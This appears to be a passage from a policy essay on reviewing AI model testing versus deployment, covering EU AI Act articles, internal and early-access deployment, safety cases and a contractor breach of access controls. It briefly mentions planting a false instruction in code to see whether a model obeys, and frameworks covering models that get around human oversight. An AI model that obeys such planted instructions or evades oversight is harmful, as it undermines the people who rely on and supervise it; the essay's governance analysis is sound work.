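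Testers, in turn, need to know about misbehaviour in ordinary use, the tools customers will give the model and the safeguards the release depends on. For example, a test team that learns of a planned email feature can add email to its next closed environment before a customer's agent emails a stranger.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act also separates tests from use. Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a developer places the AI system or model on the market or puts it into service. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of 8 July 2026 kept this clause. Other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies to these activities. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as the full clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) states.

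The Act therefore doesn't cover a closed test of an unreleased model, however dangerous the test is. Once the model is on the market, this exclusion no longer applies to new tests of it, but the Act may not contain rules suited to them.

Article 60 covers testing in real-world conditions outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications. Its main conditions are close to what an ethical impact assessment would require:

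- The provider submits a plan to a national authority and gets its approval.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with a possible extension of six more.
- Participants give informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement work, and can withdraw at any time.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

Article 60 also leaves in place any ethical review that other laws require. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. This protects companies from slow officials but weakens the protection for participants.

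The 2026 amendments to the AI Act widened the scope of real-world testing. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the original rules applied to systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose or field of use. The extended rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. They also cover AI in regulated products, and a new *Article 60a* covers a further group of products that have their own legislation, which the tests must also follow.

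Article 60 is a poor fit for a cyber test with live internet access. Such a test happens in the real world, but it is meant to discover what the model could do if misused, which is not the model's intended purpose. A lawyer could plausibly argue that it is ordinary pre-market testing, which the Act does not cover. The people the agent might attack would then have none of the protections that a job applicant gets under Article 60.

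Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is less similar to an ethical impact assessment than its name suggests. In the 2024 text, the duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who may be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Experimenters can usefully borrow these headings, but the assessment covers one organisation's use of a system and doesn't establish whether the developer's tests were safe. Anyone relying on Article 27 or 60 should check the current consolidated text, including when each part applies.

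The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its chapter on safety and security calls for qualified people with enough time and access to evaluate models rigorously and try hard to bring out their capabilities. These requirements mostly concern the quality of the evidence. A developer could probably meet them with an excellent test that put strangers at risk, although it would have to report any serious incident that resulted.

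### Use inside the company

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) has definitions that help with cases between testing and release. It defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, and deployment as releasing the system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Neither definition mentions testing, so a company could have a good safety argument for both development and deployment but none for its tests.

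By this definition, a company deploys a model when its own employees start using it for real work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and producing data, and has no current plans to release it. A review that waited for its release might therefore never take place. The Next Web adds that the model hadn't been through Anthropic's full set of pre-deployment tests.

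Anthropic partly deals with this by including some internal models in its Risk Reports. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Employees may already be using the model by then. Anthropic may well do the analysis before it publishes it, since its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its review process before internal deployment.

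Legal compliance documents can be narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the European and Californian rules, covers the company's externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's equivalent framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

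A company needs a deployment review when its employees rely on a model for real work, even if no customer sees it. If the company also runs an experiment on the model or the employees, that experiment needs its own assessment. For example, the deployment review covers an engineer who lets Model 2 edit production code. If her colleague secretly plants a false instruction in the code to see whether the model obeys, that test needs a separate assessment, which should count the engineer as an affected party.

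### Early access for a few users

Developers often give a model to a small group before general release. This limits how many people can misuse it, and the users may find faults the developer's staff missed. In 2024 Anthropic was planning tiered access for such cases (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to check whether each partner was trustworthy and whether the intended use was beneficial, which was meant to compensate for changes to the standard safeguards.

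A small group is safer only if the developer controls who is in it. In spring 2026, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to models they weren't supposed to use. According to The Next Web, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models at the time, and it was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access the day it found out, and reports that nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data.

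Early access usually needs both kinds of review, even when the developer calls it a "pilot". Suppose 20 security firms get an unfiltered model for a month, use it on their clients' networks and report what it can do. The clients face the risks of a deployed system. They agreed to hire a security firm, but they may not have agreed to try out an experimental model. The developer is also collecting results, so it needs to decide who can stop the trial and what the reports will be used for.

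### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require a safety case earlier, before a developer continues training a model.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, often using software tools, so a training run can put outsiders at risk in much the same way as a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and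 permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the meantime. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Much of the evidence for a safety case comes from tests. To show that it is safe to keep training a model that can hack, the developer may have to turn off the filters and measure how well it hacks. If the safety case covers the training but not these tests, the most dangerous step happens before the review. The developer should therefore have each dangerous test approved before using its result in the safety case.

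A rule of this kind must also specify who judges the argument and what happens during the review. A large training run is expensive to interrupt, so a reviewer inside the company will be under pressure to accept a weak case. Agreeing on regular checkpoints before the run would help, because nobody would then need to justify stopping at an inconvenient moment. The reviewer should still be able to stop the run between checkpoints.

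### One assessment or two

The strongest reason to have a single continuous assessment is that two separate ones can both miss something. The contractors' platforms were neither a public product nor a laboratory test, and for eleven months no review covered them. Developers now train, test and use a model at the same time, so the point at which one review should end and the other begin is increasingly artificial. With a single file, teams would also describe the model and its barriers only once, and one person would be responsible for all of it.

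Assessing the experiment and the deployment together would make it easier to trade harm in a test against the benefits of a product. If a model is expected to help millions of customers, one volunteer's anger or a few red-teamers' lost sleep seems negligible. A reviewer who considers only the test has to ask whether it needs to harm those people at all. A safer test would often serve the customers just as well.

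The two reviews also differ in schedule and in the kinds of harm they cover. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports months apart and limits them to catastrophic risks. An experiment team may change a test on Tuesday and want to run it on Thursday, and the harm might be a leak of one person's medical notes. Such a leak would rightly fall outside a catastrophic-risk review, and a panel that met every three months would be too slow for the team.

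It seems best to keep the two decisions separate but base them on one shared record. The record would list model versions, configurations, places where people can reach the model, and known incidents, and would name the review that covers each entry. Both reviewers could then see any entry that neither review covers, such as a contractors' platform with the filters off, and nobody should use the model there until one of them has agreed to cover it. The test reviewer could still refuse an experiment that the deployment reviewer wanted, and the deployment reviewer could refuse to release a model that had passed every test.
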